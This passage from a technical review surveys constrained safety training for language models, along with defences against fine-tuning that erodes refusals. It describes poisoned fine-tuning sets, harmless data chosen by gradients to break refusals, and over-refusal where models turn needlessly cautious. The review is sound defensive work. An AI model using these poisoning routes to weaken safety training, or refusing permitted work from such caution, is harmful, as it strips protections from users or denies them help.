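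The RePO method replaces each score C with max(C, 0) before averaging, so a harmless response counts as zero however low its score. Responses that the cost model scores as safe train the language model only to be helpful, while those it scores as unsafe also carry a penalty. The penalty's weight never falls, and it rises with the average positive score up to a cap.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, kept the limit on the average but fixed λ in advance. They maximise the average reward minus λ·max(v, 0), so the penalty is zero within the limit and proportional to the excess beyond it. For the scores −10 and 5, with a limit of zero and λ = 1, the three methods give different penalties:

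| Method | Penalty | How λ changes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | −2.5 (a bonus) | Rises and falls |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 0 | Fixed |
| RePO | 2.5 | Only rises |

Peng and colleagues prove that if λ can grow without bound, RePO's problem is equivalent to requiring a score of zero or less for every response. They could not rely on the usual theory of multipliers, which assumes that some policy is strictly inside the limit (*Slater's condition*). RePO's penalty is an average of numbers that are never negative, so no policy can bring it below its limit of zero. In practice, the equivalence does not guarantee that every response scores zero or less, because a language model assigns some probability to every possible response, including harmful ones, and the cap on λ keeps the penalty finite.

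RePO did reduce harmful responses. Peng and colleagues measured the share of safe responses both with a cost model released by Dai and colleagues, which they had also used in training, and with GPT-4:

| Model | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before safety training | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| After Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| After RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |

The two columns use different prompts, so some gap between them is expected, but it grew from 20 points before safety training to 39 after Safe RLHF and 24 after RePO. In the case of Safe RLHF, GPT-4's prompts may have been harder to make safe, or training may have improved the learned score more than it improved safety.

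The guarantee for the fixed penalty has a short proof. If all rewards lie between 0 and R and the best solution exceeds the limit by v, its penalised objective is at most R − λv. Any model within the limit achieves at least 0, so the best solution must too, which gives v ≤ R/λ. Pandit and colleagues state this bound for rewards between −R and R, but a model within the limit could then score as low as −R, so the bound should be 2R/λ.

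They used λ = 20 in their experiments. If rewards ran from 0 to 10, the guarantee would allow the cost score, which runs from 0 to 1, to exceed its limit by up to 0.5. Reducing this excess to 0.001 would require λ = 10,000, but Pandit and colleagues found that λ = 30 already made the model much less helpful. The guarantee also assumes that some model meets the limit and that training finds the best possible solution, and it covers only the average learned score. HC-RLHF, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists among the successors of Safe RLHF, is instead meant to give a high-confidence guarantee, using a held-out test.

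One advantage of scoring harm from 0 to 1 is that harmless responses can't offset harmful ones by much. If the average score is at most 0.001, at most 0.2% of responses can score 0.5 or higher.

### Where the score places the boundary

Pandit and colleagues also argue that training on pairs misplaces the boundary between safe and unsafe. When workers compare two harmless responses, the loss pushes up the score of whichever they consider more harmful. In a toy example, one very safe response has a fixed score of −0.9, and workers always rank a second harmless response as more harmful. K responses produce K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K labels, so the comparisons increasingly outweigh the labels as K grows. They calculate that with about five responses, the loss is lowest when the second response scores +0.1, which classifies it as unsafe.

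But this calculation counts each label once per response. The Safe RLHF loss includes the labels in every pair, so labels and comparisons keep the same relative weight however many pairs there are. The second response's best score x minimises −ln σ(x + 0.9) − ln σ(−x), which gives x = −0.45, well below zero.

The same holds for any number of responses if each can have its own score and the rankings agree with the labels. Suppose the highest-scoring harmless response had a positive score. In any pair with a safer response, the comparison would raise that score with a gradient of at most 1/2, while the label would lower it with a gradient of more than 1/2, so the score would have to fall. In another example, the paper reports a loss of 12.2 for a pair that the cost model ranks correctly, but the calculation treats the harmless response as the more harmful one. With the responses in the right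 order, the loss is about 0.44.

The structural argument therefore fails, but a real cost model can still misplace the boundary, because labels are noisy and a network may rely on alarming words. Pandit and colleagues give two examples of responses that the Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe. In one, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says this is impossible without a tool and suggests a locksmith. The other refuses to help obtain government data and calls the proposed method "dangerous and unethical".

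They also ran the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 responses from its own test data. It flagged all 534 harmful responses, but also 422 of the 466 harmless ones, so its accuracy was only 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies between 85% and 96% for their cost models. The papers do not explain the discrepancy, which could come from a different model version, input format or cut-off.

A constant upward shift in the scores would produce this pattern. If every score is 2 too high, the ranking of responses is still correct, and so is the direction in which the cost score pushes the language model, because that depends only on differences between scores. But the estimated excess v is also 2 too high, so the multiplier keeps rising after the model has met the limit, and training makes the model needlessly cautious. If every score is 2 too low, the multiplier falls too early, and a model that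 meets the limit according to the scores may in fact be far over it. A modest sample of fresh human labels can reveal such a shift, and the developer can correct it by moving the threshold. Errors confined to particular topics or styles are harder to find and require new training data.

Pandit and colleagues propose a classifier that learns only from harmful and harmless labels, without comparisons. Trained on the Safe RLHF data, it accepted 444 of the 466 harmless test responses and missed 8 of the 534 harmful ones. Another version, trained on 2,500 examples that they mostly wrote or selected themselves, was tested on 1,000 responses from a model trained with Safe RLHF. It passed 786, of which human experts judged 72 harmful. The old cost model passed 94, of which 8 were harmful. About 9% of the responses each one passed were harmful. The new classifier avoided many needless rejections but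 made nine times as many false acceptances. Neither is accurate enough to verify a limit of 0.1%.

The classifier performed well as a training signal. Pandit and colleagues trained four models and tested them on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 adversarial prompts. Human evaluators judged 57.0% of responses safe with the original Safe RLHF, 67.5% with only the fixed penalty added, 71.0% with only the new classifier and 91.5% with both. The classifier may have had an advantage, since their dataset included 200 similarly designed prompts. It also uses a different definition of harm, under which any information that could assist malicious use is unsafe regardless of the user's intent.

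Dai and colleagues had found the opposite. When they used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined loss. A yes-or-no label does not distinguish a mildly harmful response from a disastrous one, so rankings may add useful information. But the two classifiers differed in too many ways to settle the question. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) keeps the comparisons and tries to recover the heavy tail of the costs, the few responses whose costs are very high. Its model won 82.1% of harmlessness comparisons with the starting model, against 76.5% for Safe RLHF.

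### Training on preference pairs without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF has to sample new responses throughout training and keep several large networks in memory. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) works from a fixed set of response pairs instead. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, using a reference model as the baseline. For any score f, the model that maximizes expected f minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(f/β). Pairs labeled with which response has the higher f can therefore train the model directly.

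For a constrained problem, f is the reward minus λ times the cost, but human labels compare responses only on helpfulness or only on harm. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) therefore uses existing reward and cost models to compare responses by f. For example, response A might have a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, and response B a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. With λ = 0.2, f is 3.4 for A and 2.4 for B, so A is usually preferred. With λ = 1, f is 1 for A and 4 for B, so B is usually preferred. The algorithm relabels the pairs for the current λ, runs DPO, estimates the new model's average cost and adjusts λ. After several repetitions, it returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit.

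Liu and colleagues prove that a suitable λ solves the constrained problem if Slater's condition holds, training can produce any probability distribution over responses, and there is enough relabelled data to recover f perfectly. A network with a fixed number of weights may not satisfy these assumptions. In their experiment, the model with λ = 0.4 had an average cost of −0.58, which met a limit of zero, and earned much more reward than the first-round Safe RLHF model. But its costs had a spread of 16.70. If they followed a bell curve with that standard deviation, about 49% of the responses would score as harmful.

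SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, needs no cost model. Where workers preferred a harmful response to a harmless one, it reverses the preference before training. This takes little compute, but it provides no running estimate of whether the model meets a limit.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) removes the separate reward model. The method first runs DPO on the helpfulness rankings. By the result above, the trained model's probabilities relative to the reference model's give the reward differences between responses. A second stage combines these differences with the harm rankings to train the final model. This requires training two models instead of three, but the final Safe RLHF model still did better on the Safe RLHF test prompts, as scored by the released cost model.

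Their theory guarantees that the excess over the limit shrinks as the algorithm runs for more iterations and collects more data. The guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all the iterations. It assumes Slater's condition, a known bound on the multiplier, and raters whose choices depend only on differences in an underlying score. The preference data must also cover the responses the models produce, although an extended version of the algorithm can collect new data during training instead.

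The guarantee also requires fresh human safety labels in every iteration. Several people judge each response, and the algorithm converts the share p who call it harmful into a harm score of ln(p/(1 − p)). If none of ten people call a response harmful, p is 0 and the formula gives minus infinity, so a usable estimate needs many judgments per response. Asking 100 people about each of 300 responses would cost $150,000 per iteration at $5 a judgment.

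In their experiments, Du and colleagues therefore either fixed λ in advance or updated it with a cost model released by Dai and colleagues. As implemented, all the methods that enforce a limit during training constrain the learned score, not human-judged harm. Several also share a source of error, since *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same cost model as its harm signal. If that model scores some kind of harmful response as safe, every method that trains against it can allow such responses, so agreement between their results is weak evidence that the harm is gone.

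## Using a fixed safety dataset to correct each gradient step

A *safety dataset* pairs each of a few thousand sensitive prompts with a fixed response that people have already judged safe. The surrogate measures how much less likely the model has become to give those responses, so computing it requires no newly generated text or new labels. This avoids the need for a cost model, which has to score new responses throughout training and whose errors influence what the language model learns.

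### The likelihood of known safe responses

A language model assigns a probability to every token, and the product of these gives the probability of a whole response. For each stored pair i, the *degradation* is

Dᵢ = ln(old probability of the safe response) − ln(new probability),

where the old probability comes from the model before fine-tuning. If Dᵢ is 0.1 nats, the response is about 90% as likely as before. If Dᵢ is 5 nats, it is about 150 times less likely. A negative value means that it has become more likely.

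The simplest constraint limits the average degradation. As with average harm scores, many small gains can then offset a few severe losses. Suppose the dataset has 100 pairs. Fine-tuning makes 95 of the safe responses slightly more likely, with a degradation of −0.2 nats each, and the other five degrade by 3.8 nats each. The average degradation is zero, but those five responses are now about 45 times less likely. If they are refusals to explain how to make a poison, the model may now explain it.

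### Limiting the share of large losses

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit how many stored responses may degrade badly. Their *chance constraint* allows at most a share α of the stored pairs to degrade by more than a threshold τ. Their main experiments used 5,000 pairs, a τ of 0.1 nats and an α of 5%, so up to 250 responses could exceed the threshold.

Gradient descent can't use this share directly. A tiny change in the weights usually moves no response across the threshold, so the share stays the same and its gradient is zero. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace it with an upper bound that changes gradually:

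g = average of max(1 + β(Dᵢ − τ), 0) − α,

where β sets the steepness. Each term is at least 1 when the degradation exceeds τ, and it is never negative, so the average can't be smaller than the true share. If g ≤ 0, at most a share α of the stored responses exceeds the threshold.

The experiments used β = 10. With τ = 0.1, each term simplifies to max(10·Dᵢ, 0), and the constraint requires the average of max(Dᵢ, 0) to be at most 0.005 nats. This still limits an average, but gains can't offset losses. It can reject a model that satisfies the original chance constraint. For example, if 1% of the responses lose 0.6 nats and the rest lose nothing, the average is 0.006, which is over the limit even though only 1% of responses exceed the threshold. If no other response loses anything, the constraint also allows one response in 5,000 to lose 25 nats, which would make that response about 70 billion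 times less likely.

Entesari and Fazlyab say the resulting correction emphasises responses near or above the threshold. At these settings, however, it gives the same weight to every response with a positive degradation, whether that response has lost 0.001 nats or 5. They also describe an exponential bound, which would give severe losses far more weight. But with the same τ and α, β would have to be about 30 or more for the unchanged model to satisfy that bound.

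### Correcting the step

At each training step, the algorithm computes the step d that would improve the task fastest, and the gradient ∇g, the direction in which the safety surrogate rises fastest. It accepts d unchanged if

∇g·d ≤ −κg,

where the *gain* κ is a positive number. When the model is within the limit, g is negative, so the surrogate may rise, but only in proportion to the remaining margin. When the model is over the limit, the surrogate has to fall.

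If d breaks this rule, the algorithm makes the smallest change that satisfies it, which is to subtract λ∇g with

λ = (∇g·d + κg) / ‖∇g‖².

In a two-parameter example, the proposed step is (1, 0), the constraint gradient is (1, 1), the constraint value is −0.2 and the gain is 1.

1. The proposed step would raise the surrogate at a rate of 1·1 + 0·1 = 1.
2. The rule allows a rate of only 0.2, so the excess is 0.8.
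3. The squared length of the gradient is 2, which gives λ = 0.8/2 = 0.4.
4. The corrected step is (1, 0) − 0.4·(1, 1) = (0.6, −0.4).

The corrected step raises the surrogate at a rate of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the most the rule allows, and keeps 60% of the movement in the useful direction. If the constraint value had been +0.2, the corrected step would have been (0.4, −0.6), which lowers the surrogate and still makes some progress on the task.

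The algorithm multiplies the corrected step by the learning rate before applying it. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so a single step may use up the whole margin, and a model that exceeds the limit should return to it in one step. This holds only to the extent that g is close to linear over the step. Their experiments also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's movement. If AdamW halved the second parameter's movement in the example, the step would be (0.6, −0.2) and the surrogate would rise twice as fast as the rule allows.

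The guarantee also requires exact values of g and its gradient, which would mean processing all 5,000 pairs at every step. The experiments instead used a random batch of ten. If 5% of the stored responses have become less likely and the others have not, about 60% of batches will contain none of the degraded responses. The estimated gradient is then zero, and the algorithm applies the task step without correction.

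Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer ρ to the estimated value of g, so that the correction starts before the model reaches the limit. With a buffer of 0.1, the corrected step in the example becomes (0.55, −0.45), which uses half the margin and leaves the other half for estimation error. But g can never be lower than −α, so a buffer larger than α makes the constraint impossible to satisfy. If 5% of the responses have lost 0.1 nats each and the rest nothing, the standard error of g from a batch of ten is about 0.07, which exceeds the largest usable buffer of 0.05 when α = 5%. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 475 stored responses per step. Even with a buffer, the correction has no direction when the batch contains no degraded response.

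### Results on poisoned training data

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Qwen-3.5-4B. They first trained each model on the 5,000 safe pairs, then fine-tuned it on one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). To make the test severe, they made half of the 1,000 training examples for each task harmful requests with harmful answers. An automated classifier judged the models' responses to 700 held-out harmful prompts. They measured accuracy on 200 test questions per task.

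The experiments compared the method with plain fine-tuning and seven defences. SafeLoRA, one of the most effective defences at limiting harm, needs no extra training. After fine-tuning, it projects parts of the weight change onto directions associated with safety. Each cell below gives the harm rate and then the task accuracy, in percent. The fine-tuned results are averages over three runs.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Plain fine-tuning | SafeLoRA | Chance constraint |
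|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B, sentiment | 35.0 / 94.0 | 54.6 / 97.3 | 36.3 / 95.2 | 34.0 / 95.7 |
| Qwen-4B, news | 35.0 / 89.0 | 54.5 / 89.0 | 35.8 / 89.8 | 34.0 / 92.7 |
| Qwen-4B, mathematics | 35.0 / 17.0 | 63.7 / 63.3 | 35.8 / 13.5 | 36.0 / 26.7 |
| Qwen-9B, sentiment | 54.6 / 98.0 | 67.0 / 98.0 | 53.1 / 96.7 | 53.9 / 95.7 |
| Qwen-9B, news | 54.6 / 85.5 | 67.2 / 90.3 | 50.9 / 88.5 | 53.6 / 90.2 |
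| Qwen-9B, mathematics | 54.6 / 25.0 | 68.1 / 30.0 | 50.1 / 25.8 | 54.8 / 32.5 |
| Llama-8B, sentiment | 78.6 / 83.0 | 91.0 / 99.5 | 79.4 / 87.8 | 77.6 / 98.5 |
| Llama-8B, news | 78.6 / 85.0 | 91.5 / 98.0 | 79.0 / 91.0 | 78.5 / 92.8 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics | 78.6 / 17.5 | 89.4 / 35.5 | 77.8 / 17.3 | 79.4 / 26.8 |

Plain fine-tuning raised the harm rate by 11 to 29 percentage points. With the chance constraint, it stayed within about one point of its starting level in every row. SafeLoRA had a lower harm rate on all three Qwen-9B tasks, so Entesari and Fazlyab's claim that their method consistently outperforms the baselines is too strong. The chance constraint's clearest advantage over SafeLoRA is in mathematics, where SafeLoRA models learned almost nothing. Even there, the constraint left Qwen-4B with much lower accuracy, 26.7% instead of 63.3%, and the three runs varied by about 11 points.

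Holding harm at its starting level was harder when less of the mathematics data was harmful. With 5% to 25% harmful examples, Qwen-4B learned more mathematics, reaching 38% to 40% accuracy, but its harm rate rose from 35.0% to between 38.6% and 40.4%. The constraint limits degradation relative to the starting model, so it does not make an unsafe starting model safe. All the harm rates in the table are hundreds of times a 0.1% limit.

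Some of the method's benefit may come from continued training on safe responses rather than from limiting the share of violations. With β = 1, the unchanged model already violates the constraint, and satisfying it requires the stored responses to become at least 0.85 nats more likely on average. In one sentiment run, this setting gave a harm rate of 30.3%, slightly lower than the 32.0% with β = 10, at about the same accuracy. The extra computation roughly doubles the time per training step.

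### A separate limit for every example

The chance constraint does not limit how bad the permitted violations can be. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) instead gives each training example its own limit and penalty weight. The probability of a stored refusal must be above a minimum for each unsafe prompt, and the probability of a refusal must be below a maximum for each harmless one. The second limit prevents the model from meeting the first by refusing everything. Subject to these limits, training keeps the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions.

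Each time an example appears in a batch, its weight rises in proportion to its violation, or falls if the model does better than the limit requires. If one prompt misses its limit by 0.3 on each of ten visits and the update rate is 1, its weight rises from 0 to 3, while an easy prompt stays at 0. A limit on the average gives both prompts the same weight. Hounie and colleagues also add a squared penalty, because ordinary multipliers may not lead to the constrained solution when the problem is non-convex, as it is for neural networks.

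Some limits may be impossible to meet, for instance because a label is wrong, and the weights on those examples could grow indefinitely. The *learned relaxation* lets each limit loosen, with a penalty proportional to the square of the loosening. A formula gives the best amount of loosening. If an example's weight is zero and the coefficient on loosening equals the coefficient of the squared penalty on violations, the limit loosens by half the violation. A larger coefficient on loosening brings the result closer to the strict limits.

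Hounie and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with about 12,000 unsafe prompts. In the worst 5% of test examples, the average constraint loss was 0.09 with individual limits and 0.31 with a limit on the average. In a separate search-ranking task, tightening the average limit did not reduce the largest violations. The next table shows how far the models moved from the reference on ordinary instructions, and how often a learned cost model scored their responses to a separate set of safety prompts as harmless.

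| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Scored harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 | 71% |
| Average limit, looser | 0.37 | 53% |
| Average limit, tighter | 5 | 78% |
| Individual limits | 0.20 | 96% |
| Individual limits, relaxation price 20 | 0.12 | 77% |
| Individual limits, relaxation price 10 | 0.087 | 60% |

Strict individual limits did best on safety and also changed ordinary behaviour less than any average limit or fixed penalty in the table. Relaxing them preserved ordinary behaviour slightly better but made the model much less safe. On held-out unsafe prompts, the model with strict limits refused every time, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit lowered the win rate by 9%. The measure of refusal was crude because it counted any response that began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". These experiments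 did not use poisoned task data, so they don't show whether individual limits would outperform the chance constraint in Entesari and Fazlyab's test.

### Adjusting the penalty to the risk of each batch

Another approach examines the fine-tuning data instead of stored responses. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, combine the task loss with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, and set the balance according to a risk score s between 0 and 1:

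KL weight = 0.1 + 0.8·s, task weight = 1 − KL weight.

A batch with a risk score of 0.1 has a KL weight of 0.18, so the model learns mostly from the task. At a risk score of 0.9, the weight is 0.82, and the model stays close to where it started. The score comes from either a judge model or a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts risk from the model's internal activations before the model responds. Goel and colleagues trained the probe on a fixed set of 11,332 labelled examples, so errors in that set can still affect training.

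In a test on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, plain fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples raised the share of harmful responses to between 96% and 97%, while the adaptive method kept it between 1.7% and 9.1%. This test provides little evidence about the value of adapting, because every batch was risky. A fixed KL weight of 0.9 gave 9.3% on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7% on Llama-3.2-3B, almost the same as the adaptive method's 9.1% and 6.7%.

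Mixed data are a better test because the penalty can vary between batches. When 1% to 9% of the examples were harmful, the adaptive method kept the rate of harmful responses between 1% and 9%, compared with 63% to 95% for plain fine-tuning. Its win rates on ordinary instructions were 53% to 79%, slightly below the 59% to 80% of plain fine-tuning. The probe added almost no training time, while the judge model increased training time by about 18%.

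The results were less consistent after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems. Phi-3.5-mini's harm rate rose from 1.4% to 29.0% with plain fine-tuning and to 19.0% with the adaptive method. Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate was 12.3% with plain fine-tuning and 2.7% with the adaptive method. A likely weakness is that mathematics problems get low risk scores, so the KL penalty stays weak even while training on them erodes the model's refusals. Like any KL limit, the penalty also covers only the prompts on which it is measured, here the mathematics problems. Stored safe responses have an advantage here because they can reveal a loss of safety even when nothing in the training data looks harmful.

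### Stored responses and generated responses

A stored response is only one of many that the model could give. Suppose the starting model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, in many different wordings, and the stored refusal has a probability of one in a million. Fine-tuning could reduce the total probability of refusing to 50% without changing the probability of the stored refusal, and the measured degradation would then be zero. The surrogate can also indicate a loss of safety that has not occurred, because the old wording becomes less likely if the model starts to refuse in a new style.

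The limits that Hounie and colleagues set on individual examples can bound the probability of harmful responses when they require a stored refusal to be very likely. If the refusal has a probability of at least 99.9% on some prompt, all other responses, including harmful ones, together have at most 0.1%. This bound holds only for prompts on which the model meets the limit. When Hounie and colleagues first used prompts from the Safe RLHF data, the limits did not carry over to held-out examples. They switched to another dataset and kept only examples on which at least three annotators had agreed unanimously. Even a larger and cleaner dataset can't represent kinds of prompts that nobody has included.

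Entesari and Fazlyab's own results show that a model can become more harmful even as safe responses become more likely. Their initial training made the 5,000 safe responses more likely, as intended. It lowered Qwen-4B's harm rate from 43.0% to 35.0%, but raised Qwen-9B's from 43.4% to 54.6% and Llama-8B's from 55.3% to 78.6%. They also applied the chance constraint to models that another method, Antibody, had already made safer. The harm rate then rose by 12 to 22 points across the nine combinations of model and task. On Qwen-4B with the sentiment task, it went from 20.4% to 37.8%. Entesari and Fazlyab conclude that the likelihood of the stored responses did not fully capture the safety Antibody had added, and note that they had not retuned the thresholds for these models.

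None of these methods can show that preserving the likelihood of stored responses keeps the model's current responses safe. Entesari and Fazlyab propose applying the chance constraint to a learned score of the model's own responses instead. The constraint would then reflect changes in the model's behaviour, but it would also reintroduce the errors of a learned score.

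## Predicting safety loss from weights, gradients and activations

Training examples with no harmful content can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Xiangyu Qi and others weakened models' refusals by fine-tuning them on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions (recounted in Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, *Follow the Gradient*, 2026). In 2024 Luxi He and others traced much of this effect to a small part of such data. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples selected by their gradients raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

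Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of two models on 100 Alpaca examples. The harm rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, the harm rates were only 2.4% and 4.5%, although they reached 44.8% and 9.1% after 5,000 examples. The full fine-tuning was also unusually destructive. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% in only 25 steps, so gentler settings might have done less damage.

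Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model comply with fewer harmful prompts. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and trained six small models on each version. Gemma-3-1B often complied with twice as many harmful prompts as before. Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer after training in most languages, but it also complied with fewer ordinary requests, so it may simply have deteriorated. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese. Training in other languages generally lowered its compliance in English, so a developer who tested only in English could have missed the increase in Portuguese.

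Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that training on ordinary harmless data reduced safety only modestly in their experiments. Safety fell much further when training taught the model to answer harmless prompts that it would initially have refused, unless some superficial feature of the prompts let it learn a narrow exception. A dataset's effect on safety therefore depends partly on the model, which a content filter does not examine.

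### Scoring examples by their gradients

Let g be the gradient of the training loss on an example, η the learning rate and S a safety score that is higher for safer models. A training step on that example changes the weights by −ηg, and so changes S by about −η(g·∇S). If g is (2, 1), ∇S is (0.5, 1) and η is 0.01, the dot product is 2 and the safety score falls by about 0.02. Examples with large positive dot products should be removed because they lower the safety score most.

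Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *GradShield*, with a safety score that can be computed without generating a response. The score is the model's raw score for "I" as the first token of its answer to a harmful prompt, minus its raw score for "Sure". "I" typically begins a refusal, while "Sure" typically begins an agreement to help.

The ideal measure of an example's influence would be the difference in safety between models trained with and without it, but retraining for every example would take far too much compute. Hu and colleagues prove that this difference equals the learning rate η times the average dot product along the training path, plus an error that grows with nη², where n is the number of steps. The proof assumes a differentiable safety score, bounded updates and a small, constant learning rate. In practice, they replace the average with a calculation on the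 starting model and use a single harmful prompt. Scoring the whole dataset then takes about as long as one pass of training.

Some evidence suggests that the first few tokens matter as much as this score assumes. When Guo and colleagues made a fine-tuned Llama model begin its responses with "I'm sorry", its harm rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. "I" can also begin "I can help", but the score for "Sure" still rose when Hu and colleagues trained on harmful responses with that opening. However, a score based on the first token would count a response as safe if it refused and then gave the dangerous information anyway, as some did in the Safe RLHF experiments.

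Hu and colleagues tested the method by training Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The harm rate was 98% without a filter, 7% after filtering with the content classifier Llama Guard, and 1% with GradShield. GradShield's advantage over Llama Guard was larger when the 100 examples were not openly harmful: the rates were then 75%, 53% and 1%. When 90% of the data was harmful, one round of filtering left the harm rate at 95% and a second reduced it to 25%.

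These tests show that the score can find damaging examples that someone has added to a dataset. They provide less evidence about datasets that are harmless throughout. Alpaca's examples generally scored lower than the harmful ones, yet in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, training all of Llama's weights on 100 Alpaca examples was enough to break its refusals. GradShield guards against this by first training on all the data and running a safety evaluation, which Hu and colleagues assume is reliable. It filters the data only if the model fails, then retrains and evaluates the model again after each round of filtering. If each evaluation were a $15,000 full test, two rounds of filtering would require three evaluations, costing $45,000.

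Reddy and colleagues applied gradient scores to a much larger dataset, Tulu 3, which has 939,343 examples. They compressed the gradient of each layer to 64 numbers and used only the last four blocks of a small model, so scoring took about an hour on eight processors. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses, and trained three other models on the rest. An automated search for prompts that defeat refusals succeeded less often against all three:

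| Model | All data | Filtered by a judge model | Filtered by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient score detected something the judge model missed, and it transferred from the small scoring model to the others. But most of the successful attacks still worked, and because the score only ranks examples, a developer cannot use it to predict the harm rate after training.

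A stricter test is whether the whole ranking is right, including the middle. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. Their own score, SQSD, requires two extra training runs, one on harmful examples and one on safety preferences. The resulting weight changes define a danger direction and a safety direction. An example's score is the cosine similarity between its update and the danger direction, minus the similarity with the safety direction, added up over the weight matrices. They divided 5,000 Dolly examples into five groups by predicted risk, trained Qwen3-8B on each group and measured the harm rate:

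| Score | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier gradient score | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Similarity of activations | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The earlier gradient score from He and others gave the safest group the highest predicted risk. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same score ordered all five groups of Dolly examples correctly, so a score that works on one model may not work on another. SQSD ordered the groups correctly in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. Gradient scores make errors partly because short responses tend to score higher even when they do no more damage. When Wang and colleagues removed the correction for update size, the gap between SQSD's highest and lowest groups fell from 69 points to 13.

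Even a good ranking may not identify a safe dataset. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. Training all of Llama's weights on them still gave a harm rate of 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. The groups that SQSD ranked safest reduced safety much less, but Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA, so the results are not directly comparable.

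### Measuring activations instead of responses

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a text. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, use them to compare the safety of whole models without generating any responses. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on fixed conversations, some ordinary and some designed to break its refusals, and record the activations just before each response.
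2. Find the few directions in which the activations vary most during ordinary conversations.
3. At each turn, measure the angle between the activations' movement and the direction that leads away from this ordinary region.
4. Compare the distributions of these angles between kinds of conversation, using a symmetrical relative of KL divergence.

A model scores as safer if its activations in adversarial conversations differ clearly from those in ordinary ones. It also scores as safer if its activations in an adversarial conversation stay distinct throughout from those in a version where the assistant refuses.

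Lin and colleagues validated the N-GLARE score against 21 red-teaming protocols with more than 7,000 test cases. For over 40 models, N-GLARE gave safety rankings similar to those from red-teaming, using less than 1% of the tokens and running time. Agreement declined somewhat as they added models. The ranking included models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, which are easier to tell apart than two checkpoints from the same training run.

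They also followed the score during training, which is closer to what a developer needs. When they trained models to be safer, one version of the score changed before the refusal rate did in 74% of runs, with a median lead of 4.4 steps. But it didn't reliably change before the rate of unsafe responses, leading it in 45% of runs and lagging behind it in 48%. The score also has no natural units, so a developer can't tell which value corresponds to a harm rate of 0.1%.

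Activations can also help assess training data. Researchers average a model's activations over responses that show some trait, such as compliance with harmful requests, and subtract the average over responses that don't. The difference is a direction for that trait. If the model's own answers average 1 along this direction and a training set's answers average 3, training on that set would probably strengthen the trait. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors projected training data onto directions for character traits. DataShield, which Reddy and colleagues describe, uses a direction for compliance and ranks documents by how far they shift along it.

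These directions appear to be stable, so a developer might be able to reuse one for many candidates. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), directions for four traits form early in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B and can still steer the finished chat model. But steering tests only whether adding a direction to the activations changes the model's behaviour. To validate the direction as a predictor, researchers would have to train on datasets with different projections onto it and measure how much the trait changes.

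### The local quadratic estimate

Gradient scores treat safety as a straight slope, on which two equal steps do twice the damage of one. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate that includes curvature. They assume that the starting model already gives ideal responses to a set of sensitive prompts, so any departure from them counts as a loss of safety. For a weight change Δθ, the loss is

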